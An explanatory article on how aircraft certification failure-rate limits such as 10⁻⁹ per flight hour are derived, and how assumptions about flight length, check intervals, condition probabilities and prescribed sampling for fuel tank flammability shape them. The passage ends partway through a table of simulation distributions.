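# Failure-rate claims in aircraft certification: how they are derived and what they assume about operation and sampling

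## What a certified failure rate is and where one in a billion comes from

Before an airline may carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, an aviation authority has to approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer earns the certificate by showing that the design complies with a published code of airworthiness rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificate, and the code for large aircraft is Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a parallel code, CS-25. A manufacturer that wants approval from both has to satisfy both codes wherever they differ, or obtain an exemption or a special finding. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) brought the American text on aircraft systems close to the European one, partly to spare manufacturers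 that double work.

In both codes, paragraph 25.1309 covers the safety of systems. It applies to nearly everything on board that performs a function and can fail, such as electrical power, cockpit displays and flight controls. The unit of analysis is the failure condition, which is an effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft or the people in or around it. The European wording, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which also contains 25.1309, sorts these conditions by severity. If a condition would be catastrophic, the manufacturer has to show that it is "extremely improbable" and that no one failure can cause it alone. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote", and a major one "remote".

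The rule does not give figures for those three terms. In the United States, the figures are in FAA guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular describes one acceptable way of complying and does not have the force of law. It matches the classes, terms and numbers as follows.

| Severity | Effect | Permitted likelihood, in words | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
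|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable: at least once in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote: not in the life of each aircraft, but several times across a number of them | 10⁻⁵ or less |
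| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people outside the flight crew | Extremely remote: a few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: never in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times analysts expect the failure condition to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, analysts usually take the probability of the failure condition on one typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight in hours.

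The boundaries between classes are less strict than they appear in the table. The FAA interprets "on the order of" as allowing a factor of three for the two rarest classes, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still qualify as extremely improbable. It says component failure data are seldom precise enough to support a finer distinction. The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic is also a policy choice. During the 2024 rulemaking, Canada's authority argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA declined because the change would have departed from long-standing practice and from the European text.

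The vocabulary has also changed over the decades. Two older rules in Part 25 still use "extremely remote" for what 25.1309 now calls "extremely improbable", and the amendments proposed in EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) cover the "legacy term" "improbable failure condition".

### The derivation

In an appendix to the circular, the FAA traces the numbers to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British Civil Aviation Authority estimated that severe accidents then occurred about once per million flight hours, and that the design of aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of them. Systems on the new aircraft should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours, a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

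That is a limit on the sum of all catastrophic failure conditions, and nobody can check a sum until every system on the aircraft has its own analysis. The British authority found this onerous and somewhat impractical. So it assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ (severe accidents per hour) × 1/10 (share due to systems) ÷ 100 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

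The figure went into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. The FAA adopted it in the first version of its circular, in September 1982, and it has not changed since.

Other accounts of the history agree on the last two steps but differ on the first. EASA cites "historical evidence" of one serious accident per million hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and does not mention Concorde. It says the hundred conditions were assumed "arbitrarily", a word that also appears in an older European text, the Joint Aviation Authorities' *AMJ25.1309*.

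*Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) begins with automatic landing in the early 1960s, when systems became so interconnected that rules for particular parts were no longer enough, and turns to Concorde afterwards. Vincent also gives a higher accident rate, about four per million hours from all causes in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million, which regulators then tightened to one per ten million because a new objective ought to improve on the past. If Vincent is right, 10⁻⁷ required a fourfold improvement, whereas in the FAA's and EASA's versions it only held new aircraft to the existing level. The accident rates may differ simply because they cover different accidents.

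The assumed number of catastrophic conditions, one hundred, is the weakest input. Neither the regulators nor Vincent support it with a count from a real aircraft. If a design had three hundred such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the sum would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the original target, and no single analysis would show the excess. But Vincent remarks that few conditions are catastrophic for the aircraft as a whole, and a design with only twenty would be well within the target. EASA also planned to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities, although their accident history could not have supplied the first step of the derivation.

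### A fleet at the limit

A hypothetical fleet of 5,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 60,000 hours before it retires, would fly 3 × 10⁸ hours in all. If a failure condition has a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, its expected count over the life of the fleet is 0.3, and the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 per cent. That fits the verbal definition, an event that nobody anticipates in the life of the type, but only loosely. At the tolerated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected count is 0.9 and the chance is 59 per cent, which no longer fits the definition.

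If each of the hundred conditions has a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the systems of one type of aircraft would be expected to cause 30 catastrophic events. This is consistent with the derivation, because its starting premise of one severe accident per million hours would give the same fleet 300 severe accidents from all causes.

The authorities are not aiming for thirty lost aircraft. The FAA writes that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They are used to judge what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, one failure condition at a time, alongside a good deal of unquantified judgement. A design calculated to meet 10⁻⁹ still fails the assessment if experience suggests that the failure condition can occur. A calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable, because both the inputs and the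 method are uncertain.

The calculation also leaves out many causes of accidents. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on errors by crews or mechanics. Paragraph 25.1309 does not cover structural strength or the aircraft's inherent stall behaviour, and its probability requirements do not apply to bursting engine rotors, escape slides or emergency lighting. For the slides and lighting, the agency found no way to define the evacuations it would have to average over. A type's certification figures therefore do not give its expected accident rate.

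The FAA defends keeping the old values by citing aircraft's safety record in service. This is a fair defence of the whole method, which combines the numbers with design principles and engineering judgement. But it provides little evidence about whether 10⁻⁹ is the right number, because the number's contribution to that record can't be separated from the rest of the method's.

A test also could not settle whether a particular design meets this rate. To be 95 per cent confident that a constant failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, ten times as many hours as the hypothetical fleet flies in its entire life.

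### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

The oldest of those design principles is fail-safe design. The designer has to assume that any one element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and the result must not be catastrophic. The previous edition of the circular, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), contains the same assumption and defines the flight as lasting from brake release until the aircraft has slowed to a stop on the ground. A manufacturer therefore cannot argue that a part needs no backup because it fails only once in ten billion hours. For this reason, the Concorde standard gave no figure for an individual catastrophic condition, and when the British authority later added 10⁻⁹, it did not extend it to single failures.

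Such a rule has a sound statistical basis. A manufacturer that relies on a single part has to establish that part's failure rate down to one in a billion hours, and no body of evidence is large enough for that. If two parts must both fail within the same hour, each needs a rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for the two rates to multiply to 10⁻⁹. A handful of aircraft can accumulate the roughly 100,000 failure-free hours needed to support a rate like that.

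Relying on two channels adds the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose that each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels, such as a fluid leak or the loss of a shared power supply, the joint probability is at least 10⁻⁸, which is a hundred times higher and above the 10⁻⁹ limit. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. It also asks for separate studies of shared locations, outside events such as bird strikes or tyre bursts, and common errors in design or maintenance.

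Some manufacturers have sought an exception to the principle. In the 2024 rulemaking, the FAA proposed that designers must consider single failures, however rare, when they work out how a failed system loads the structure. Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's authority wanted to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing supported the FAA's position. The FAA refused, saying that it had never accepted such a demonstration for a single failure and that the exclusion would reduce safety. The corresponding European rule does not explicitly mention single failures, which the FAA lists as a significant difference between the two codes.

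The FAA allows narrow exceptions. It does not require applicants to consider a single failure in combination with weather or an operational event that is itself extremely remote. It also excludes a failure that any experienced person would agree cannot happen, but the applicant may not use probability to make that case.

Design mistakes need a different remedy because they are present in every copy of a system from the first day. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the authorities rely on development assurance, a planned process of writing, checking and tracing requirements. The functional hazard assessment, an early review of what each function does and how serious its loss would be, determines how strict that process must be. This strictness is graded by development assurance level (DAL), from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would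 not affect safety. Software is assigned a level but no failure rate because it does not wear out or break at random.

### The average and its weights

An average per flight hour has to be an average over something. By the FAA's definition it covers every flight the type will ever make, with calm days and storms in whatever proportion the fleet meets them. Suppose that flights fall into kinds of conditions c, that a share w(c) of all flights takes place in condition c, and that the failure condition has probability p(c) on such a flight. The average probability per flight is then

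P = Σ w(c) × p(c), where the shares w(c) add up to 1.

When conditions vary continuously, as wind speed does, an integral replaces the sum. Together, the shares form the sampling measure, which is the probability distribution over flights, weather, encounters or inputs that an analyst uses to average a failure rate or a tester uses to draw tests.

For many parts, the sampling measure hardly matters. If a relay fails equally often in all weather, p(c) is the same for every condition and the shares drop out of the sum. When failure is much more likely in some conditions than in others, the rate depends as much on the shares as on the machine.

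Take an invented system that helps to control an aircraft during landing. In a crosswind above 20 knots it fails catastrophically in 4 landings out of 10 million (4 × 10⁻⁷), and in any other wind in 2 out of 10 billion (2 × 10⁻¹⁰). If one landing in 100 has the strong crosswind, then

P = 0.01 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.99 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing.

If the share is one in 300, then

P = 0.0033 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.9967 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing.

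For a failure condition specific to one phase of flight, the FAA converts the probability per flight to a rate per hour by dividing by one hour, so these figures can be compared directly with 10⁻⁹. Allowing for the factor of three, the first fails and the second passes, although the system is the same and only the assumption about wind differs.

The two shares are close to real ones. The FAA's list of accepted probabilities has two values for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off and landing. One is 10⁻² per flight, from older guidance on automatic landing and low-visibility operations. The other is 3 × 10⁻³, from a 2017 study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

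A passenger landing in a strong crosswind faces a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a hundred times the first average and 260 times the second. This is the specific risk, the risk under one stated condition, and it does not depend on how often that condition occurs. If an airline had a strong crosswind on one landing in five, its average risk would be 8 × 10⁻⁸, with an aircraft that the manufacturer had certified at 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

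Because averaging can hide risks, the authorities restrict it in some cases. Analysts may average over wind conditions, but the FAA says that for a distinct condition the design has to cover, such as flight in cloud or landing in very low visibility, they should usually set the probability to 1, as though every flight met it. When a failure matters only during one phase of flight, the applicant may not make the risk look smaller by averaging it over the hours spent in cruise.

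The rule also limits one kind of specific risk. A latent failure, which goes unnoticed when it happens, can leave an aircraft flying for weeks one failure away from catastrophe, even while the fleet average stays below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The earlier American rules did not prevent such an aircraft from being certified. *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments* collects the comments and responses from EASA's rulemaking on the problem, which took years. EASA changed its code in January 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant must now also show that the catastrophe is still remote when the hidden failure is already present, with a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.

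## A redundant system: flight length, check intervals and accepted probabilities

In a redundant system, several parts must fail before the aircraft is in danger. Engineers can measure how often each part fails, but the rest of the calculation depends on assumptions about flight length, how often mechanics check for hidden faults and how often the aircraft meets bad conditions. In an appendix to its 2024 circular, the FAA describes the calculation in four steps, treating an aircraft's life as a long series of average flights.

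### The four steps

The applicant first estimates the average flight length by dividing the hours the fleet is expected to fly over its service life by the expected number of flights. It forecasts both figures from its own expectations and from experience with similar aircraft types. It also estimates how long each phase lasts, from take-off to landing, and adds taxi time where that matters.

The second step gives the probability of the failure condition on one such flight. Suppose that a part works at the start of the flight and fails at a constant rate λⱼ during phase j, which lasts Tⱼ hours. The probability that it fails during the flight is

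P = 1 − e^−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + … + λₙTₙ),

which for small values is close to the sum in brackets. If several independent parts must all fail, analysts multiply their probabilities. If the failures do harm only in a certain order, analysts must also allow for the chance of that order.

The third step averages over many flights, because a latent failure can carry over from one flight to the next. If nobody checks a part between flights, the probability that it has failed by the end of flight k is

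Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ + (1 − Pₖ₋₁) × p,

where p is the probability that it fails during a single flight. A check, with a repair if necessary, resets the value to zero. Analysts add up the values for all flights in the aircraft's life, or in a shorter period after which the pattern of checks repeats, and divide by the number of flights. In the fourth step they divide that average by the length of the average flight, which gives the average probability per flight hour.

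The FAA distinguishes at-risk time from exposure time. At-risk time is the period in which a failure can affect the aircraft, perhaps a few minutes if the failure matters only during landing. Exposure time is the period between one moment when an item is known to work and the next, which may be months for a latent failure.

The FAA asks for the constant failure rate of a mature part, which applies after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. The calculated figure therefore holds only if airlines replace ageing parts in time.

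*Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages, shows how much redundancy raises the failure rate that each part can have. Its author helped update the industry's handbook of safety assessment methods. For a system to have a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour on ten-hour flights, a single part would need a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. With two parallel parts, each can have a rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and with four, each can have a rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in about 1,800 hours. These figures assume that every part works at departure and that the parts fail independently.

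### Flight length

The same article compares two systems whose failure would be catastrophic. The first has a constant hazard of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second has a hazard of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour during the first half hour of each flight and none afterwards.

| | Constant hazard | Hazard in first half hour only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per ten-hour flight | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Divided by ten hours | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
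| Probability per two-hour flight | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Divided by two hours | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| FAA's rule for hazards confined to one phase | does not apply | 10⁻⁸ |

On a long-haul aircraft, both systems just meet the limit for catastrophic failure conditions. On a short-haul aircraft, the second system exceeds it by more than the tolerated factor of three, because its risk grows with the number of take-offs and the short-haul aircraft makes five times as many per hour flown. A manufacturer that forecast ten-hour flights would have certified the second system at a fifth of its true rate if airlines then flew two-hour routes.

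The last row applies the FAA's rule for failures confined to one phase of flight (paragraph 7.6.1.4 of the circular). The rule divides the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length. The second system's result is then 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on every type of aircraft, and it doesn't meet the requirement on any of them.

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* rejects this rule as a misunderstanding. It argues that analysts divide by flight length so that one limit can serve both short-haul and long-haul types. The aim, it says, is to control deaths per passenger mile, and hours can stand in for miles because large airliners cruise at similar speeds. EASA's version of the calculation has no such exception. Several commenters raised the same objection during the American rulemaking.

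The objection has force, because on a ten-hour flight both systems put passengers at the same risk, 10⁻⁸, yet the FAA would accept one and refuse the other. But the FAA's rule has an advantage that the article does not address, which is that the decision on a take-off or landing function does not depend on the forecast of flight length. That forecast is one of the assumptions most likely to be invalidated by airlines' later decisions.

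For redundant parts, the error is in the opposite direction. If two parts must both fail during the same flight, the probability per flight grows with the square of the flight's length, so the probability per hour still grows in proportion to length. With four parts, the probability per flight grows with the fourth power and the probability per hour with the cube. The four-part system that reaches 10⁻¹⁰ per hour on ten-hour flights would reach 8 × 10⁻¹³ on two-hour flights. Forecasting flights that are too short is therefore dangerous, because it underestimates the failure rate.

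Using the average flight length can also understate the risk, even when the forecast is right. If half of a fleet's flights last two hours and half last ten, the average is six. For a system that fails only if two parts fail on the same flight, a calculation based on six hours gives 36 units of risk (six squared). The true average is 52 (the mean of 4 and 100), so the real rate is 44 per cent higher than the calculated one. If four parts must fail, the real rate is almost four times the calculated one, which exceeds the factor of three. MathPages notes that the standard method does not account for the spread of flight lengths.

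The FAA requires a better model when the average flight is clearly unrepresentative. In its example, a fluid leak becomes critical only after eight hours, so a calculation based on a four-hour average flight would give a risk of zero. For long routes far from any diversion airport, the agency tells applicants to consider the longest flight with the longest diversion instead of the average flight.

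### Latent failures and check intervals

In this example, a function has a main part and a backup, and losing both is catastrophic. The main part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the crew notices at once. The backup fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody notices until a mechanic tests it.

The probability that the backup has already failed rises from zero after a check to its failure rate times the check interval just before the next one. On average it is half that. Multiplying by the failure rate of the main part gives the average rate of catastrophe, as long as flights are short compared with the interval:

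average rate ≈ 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ × (check interval) ÷ 2.

| Check interval | Probability that the backup has failed, just before the check | Catastrophic rate per hour, average | Catastrophic rate per hour, just before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |

The three rows describe the same hardware and differ only in the maintenance schedule, which changes the certified rate by a factor of a hundred. If nobody ever tested the backup during a life of 60,000 hours, the average rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, three hundred times the limit. An airline that skipped every other check would double the rate.

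For such pairs of failures, the 2024 rule limits the risk that remains once the latent failure is present to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The applicant must also show that further protection, such as a monitor that would reveal the latent failure, is impractical. The latent failures that could combine with any one active failure (one that is apparent when it happens) may have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

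In the example, the main part's failure rate is exactly at the 10⁻⁵ limit whatever the check interval. A 1,000-hour interval also just meets the latency limit of 1 in 1,000, but the design still fails because the average comes to 5 × 10⁻⁹. The FAA notes that a design at the latency limit needs a remaining risk of about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that one with a remaining risk of 10⁻⁵ must keep latency to 1 in 10,000.

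That last figure allows a check every 100 hours. It comes from multiplying the two limits without averaging over the interval, which assumes that every flight is the last one before the check. Including the factor of one half gives 200 hours, and also including the factor of three gives 600. The same failure rates can therefore justify intervals that differ sixfold, depending on how much of the available tolerance the applicant uses.

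The FAA first proposed to write the 1-in-1,000 limit into the rule for every significant latent failure, meaning any that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, objected that the limit would then apply even when four or five failures had to coincide. The FAA moved the general limit into guidance and kept it in the rule only for pairs of failures that together would be catastrophic. Designers must eliminate other significant latent failures where practical and otherwise minimize how long they go undetected. This requirement does not apply if the system would meet its probability limits with the latent failure assumed present from the start.

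In its guidance, the FAA prefers automatic monitoring to tests at power-up, and either to scheduled maintenance at long intervals. It accepts that meeting the 1 in 1,000 limit can sometimes do harm, for instance if mechanics must take apart a complex installation beside the runway and might reassemble it wrongly.

### The FAA's worked example

The circular's worked example of the two limits uses flights of 2.5 hours and seven combinations of failures that would each be catastrophic. The printed table wrongly gives two failure rates as 10⁶ per hour instead of 10⁻⁶ and labels some per-flight values as per flight hour.

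With those errors corrected, the seven combinations add up to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The design therefore passes the average test but fails both of the other limits, for different reasons.

One latent failure has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a check interval of 1,000 hours, so its probability just before the check is 4 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would reduce this to an acceptable 1 in 1,000. Another latent failure leaves the aircraft exposed to two active failures with rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ per hour. Together they come to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is three times the limit on remaining risk, and the FAA tolerates at most twice the limit at this level. The FAA adds the per-flight values instead, but the total is still too high. Mechanics already check for this latent failure every ten hours, and checking every five would not help, because the limit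 assumes that the latent failure has already happened. The designer would need more reliable parts or a check before every flight.

### Making the checks happen

A calculated failure rate that depends on a check is valid only if the check is done. The 2024 rule makes the applicant list such checks, where necessary, as certification maintenance requirements, which are mandatory scheduled tasks in the airworthiness limitations section of the maintenance instructions. The FAA still allows small adjustments to the check intervals and, in exceptional cases, short extensions, on the grounds that the calculations behind the intervals are uncertain.

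Some latent failures are found only in a repair shop, after a mechanic has removed the unit for another reason. Applicants may count those visits as checks if the unit comes off the aircraft more often than the analysis requires. But if the manufacturer makes the unit more reliable, airlines remove it less often, and any latent failure inside it stays undetected for longer.

### The disputed third step

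For many years the FAA's guidance on these calculations consisted of two ambiguous sentences. In 2002 an international working group wrote a full procedure, known as the Arsenal draft, which the European authority adopted. The FAA circulated nearly the same text for comment in 2022 but published a different version in 2024.

The published formula for latent failures now takes the probability for one unspecified flight, rather than the sum over all N flights, and divides it by N. MathPages calls the result incoherent, and the criticism is fair. If the flight is the last before a check, its probability is about N × p, where p is the chance that the failure arises on any one flight. Dividing by N leaves p, so the result no longer depends on the check interval.

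The article illustrates the problem with a fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. If each occurrence lasts for 10 flights, the fleet makes 70 flights with the fault. If mechanics check only every 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000 flights with it, and the risk is a thousand times greater even though the fault arises just as often.

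For catastrophic conditions, the distinction between arising and being present matters little, because the event happens on one flight and ends it. It matters a great deal for a major failure condition that can stay hidden, where the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour. Suppose such a fault arises at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and is checked for every 1,000 hours. That rate is within the limit. But the average probability that the fault is present on a given flight is 5 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing this by flight length gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for ten-hour flights and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for two-hour flights, both above the limit.

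The second way of counting follows the formula in MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, which also covers a condition that needs two latent failures with a shared check interval. For that condition, the averaging factor is one third instead of one half, but the interval is squared. For two parts with rates of 10⁻⁶ per hour on nine-hour flights, the score rises from 3 × 10⁻⁶ with checks every 9,000 hours to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with checks every 72,000 hours. Making the interval eight times as long therefore raises the score about sixtyfold.

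The FAA's wording supports both readings. Its definition of the average counts the number of times a condition occurs, which suggests the probability that the condition arises. But according to its appendix, the probability grows with the number of flights during the latency period, which is true only of the probability that the condition is present. In the text that introduces the faulty formula, applicants are also still told to add up the probabilities for the separate flights. The circular describes only one acceptable way to comply, so an applicant can propose the European calculation instead, as MathPages recommends.

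### Accepted probabilities

Many failures are dangerous only when combined with something outside the system, such as a gust, a rejected take-off or a fire. Appendix E of the circular lists probabilities for such conditions that applicants may use without further justification. For example, it gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for a rejected take-off and 4 × 10⁻⁸ for a fire in a cargo compartment. The more recent figures come from studies by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the FAA between 2002 and 2017. The list also gives an older figure for several conditions.

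| Condition | Older value, per flight | NLR value, per flight | Older value divided by NLR value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind above 25 knots at take-off and landing | 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| Tailwind above 10 knots at take-off and landing | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 |
| Flying faster than the maximum operating speed | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻³ | 5 |
| Stall | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 200 |
| Situation that requires a stall warning | 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 |

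The wind values differ by little more than the method's tolerance, but the stall values differ by much more. If a missing stall warning would be catastrophic whenever the crew needed one, the combined probability of needing the warning and not having it would have to stay at or below 10⁻⁹ per flight. The warning could then be unavailable on at most 1 flight in 10 million using the older stall value, or 1 in 4,000 using the newer one. A simple device can meet the second limit, but the first requires several independent channels. The FAA prints the two values side by side and does not say which to use.

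The sources of the two figures probably counted different events. By the older values, one in a thousand situations that called for a stall warning ended in a stall, compared with one in eighty by the NLR values.

The list shows other signs of mixed origins. Where it gives a rate both per flight and per flight hour, dividing the first by the second gives the average flight length in the data. This is about 1.7 hours for stalls and for lavatory fires, 2.5 hours for a flight condition of zero g or less, and 6.7 hours for excessive speed. For jettisoning fuel it is 0.6 hours, which is hard to believe. Swapping the two fuel figures would make it 1.7 hours, so they may be printed in the wrong order. An applicant who combines several entries is averaging over different fleets.

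The aircraft's design has to cover ordinary icing, so the list gives it a probability of 1. Freezing rain and freezing drizzle, which have larger drops, have a probability of 10⁻² per flight hour. Weight and balance also have a probability of 1, and their values are assumed to be spread evenly over the approved range. This is a sampling convention, since airlines do not load aircraft evenly across the range. If the list has no accepted figure for a condition, such as air colder than −70 °C, the applicant must use 1 or justify a lower value.

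Multiplying the probability of a condition by that of a failure is valid only if the two are independent, and the FAA asks applicants to verify this or account for the dependence. The two can easily be dependent, as they are for stalls. Airliners in service have working stall warnings, so the observed rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is the rate at which crews stall despite being warned. An analyst who multiplied this rate by the probability that the warning system is broken would be using a rate that working warnings had kept low.

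The FAA also limits how far the rarity of a condition can justify an unreliable safeguard. At the listed rate of cargo fires, a fire suppression system could be out of action on one flight in forty, and the combined probability of a fire and a failed system would still be 10⁻⁹ per flight. It therefore says that any single failure that disables a protective system with no redundancy should meet the criteria for a major failure condition, which means about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

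### Justifying the assumptions

Paragraph 7.9 of the circular states that an analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions, data and techniques. The applicant must identify and justify these in the safety analysis, including failure rates, exposure times and the independence of faults. In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, recommended that the FAA give its engineers written guidance and training on this point for designs with new technology. The FAA cites the circular as its response.

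The preferred evidence is experience with identical or similar parts, with allowance for differences in design, use and environment. Where no such evidence exists for an assumption that decides whether the design passes, the applicant can either build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. In the example with the main part and backup, a 100-hour check interval gives an average probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the backup's failure rate could be twice the assumed value before the average reached 10⁻⁹. With a 600-hour interval, the result is already at the edge of the tolerance, and any unfavorable error would put it outside.

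A manufacturer that assumed a cautious failure rate for a new part, such as 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, could later use service data to lengthen the check interval. It would need about three million hours without a failure to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. A fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in a little over three years, and the interval could then be four times as long.

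The FAA says this follow-up may be done to relieve the applicant of excess caution. Paragraph 7.9 has no matching step for checking whether the flight lengths, failure rates and frequencies in an approved analysis have turned out worse than assumed. The authority can issue an airworthiness directive to correct an unsafe condition found through experience, but by then the type is already in service.

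## Fuel tank flammability: a rule that prescribes the random sample

In most safety analyses, the applicant forecasts its own flight lengths and can sometimes choose between accepted probabilities. For fuel tanks that could explode, the FAA gives the applicant much less choice, prescribing the distributions of weather, fuel and flight length and the computer program that draws simulated flights from them.

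These rules followed the 1996 loss of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 whose centre fuel tank exploded off Long Island, killing everyone on board. Similar explosions happened in two Boeing 737s on the ground, in Manila in 1990 and in Bangkok in 2001. The FAA's final rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), lists what the three explosions had in common: the outside temperature was above 80 °F (27 °C), the aircraft was on the ground or had recently taken off, and the tank held little or no fuel beyond a residue. Investigators could not establish what had ignited the vapour in any of the three.

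Until then, designers had assumed that a tank could contain flammable vapour, and concentrated on removing sources of ignition. In 2001 the FAA ordered manufacturers to search their designs for more sources, but the searches missed some. In one case, a badly installed screw could fall into the windings of a fuel pump. In another, a Boeing 777 flew for over 30 days with an open vent hole between its centre tank and a wheel bay, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapour. The FAA concluded that searches were unlikely to find every source, and estimated that they and related measures would prevent only half of future explosions. Airbus put the figure at 75 to 90 per cent. The FAA therefore added a second safeguard, a limit on the share of operating time during which the vapour can burn.

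### Where 3 per cent comes from

The flammability limit is based on tanks with a good safety record. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2005) for the Boeing 747, an advisory group compared two kinds of tank in 1998. Unheated wing tanks contained flammable vapour for 2 to 4 per cent of operating time, and the group judged their safety record adequate. Centre tanks heated by air-conditioning equipment beneath them contained flammable vapour for 15 to 30 per cent of the time. The group proposed a limit of 7 per cent for new designs. The FAA later settled on 3 per cent, but kept 7 per cent as the threshold above which manufacturers must modify certain existing types.

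Although this derivation makes no use of the 10⁻⁹ limit, the FAA's own estimates lead close to it. In 2008 the FAA put the historical rate of explosions on aircraft with heated centre tanks at one per 100 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. It assumed that the rate rises and falls with the share of time in which the vapour is flammable, which it then estimated at 12 to 24 per cent for these tanks. If other measures prevent half of the explosions and this share falls to 3 per cent, the remaining rate is between

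10⁻⁸ × 1/2 × 3/24 ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸ × 1/2 × 3/12 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The starting rate is based on only three accidents. The calculation also assumes that a spark is no more likely when the vapour is flammable than at other times.

*Appendix M to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations limits the fleet average to 3 per cent for tanks that normally run empty and lie at least partly inside the fuselage. For other tanks, the limit is 3 per cent or the level of a conventional unheated aluminium wing tank, whichever is higher. One way to meet the limit is an inerting system, which feeds nitrogen-enriched air into the tank so that the vapour has too little oxygen to burn. Flammable time while the system is running may contribute at most 1.8 percentage points, and so may flammable time while it is out of order, but the total must stay within 3 per cent.

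### Simulating a flight

The FAA requires applicants to calculate the average with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random cases and averages the results. It accepts a qualitative argument instead only for conventional unheated aluminium wing tanks. *Fuel Tank Flammability Assessment Method User's Manual* (Summer, 2021) describes the FAA's program, an Excel workbook. For each flight, the program draws four quantities from distributions that Appendix N of the Code of Federal Regulations prescribes.

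| Random quantity | Prescribed distribution |
|---|---|
| Air temperature on the ground | Bell curve centred on 59.95 °F (15.5 °C), with a standard deviation of 17.28 °F above the centre and 20.14 °F below it |
| Air temperature at cruising altitude | Bell curve centred on −70 °F (−57 °C), with a standard deviation of 8 °F |
| Flash point of the fuel, the lowest temperature at which a flame briefly ignites its vapour | Bell curve centred on 120 °F (49 °C), with a standard deviation of 8 °F |
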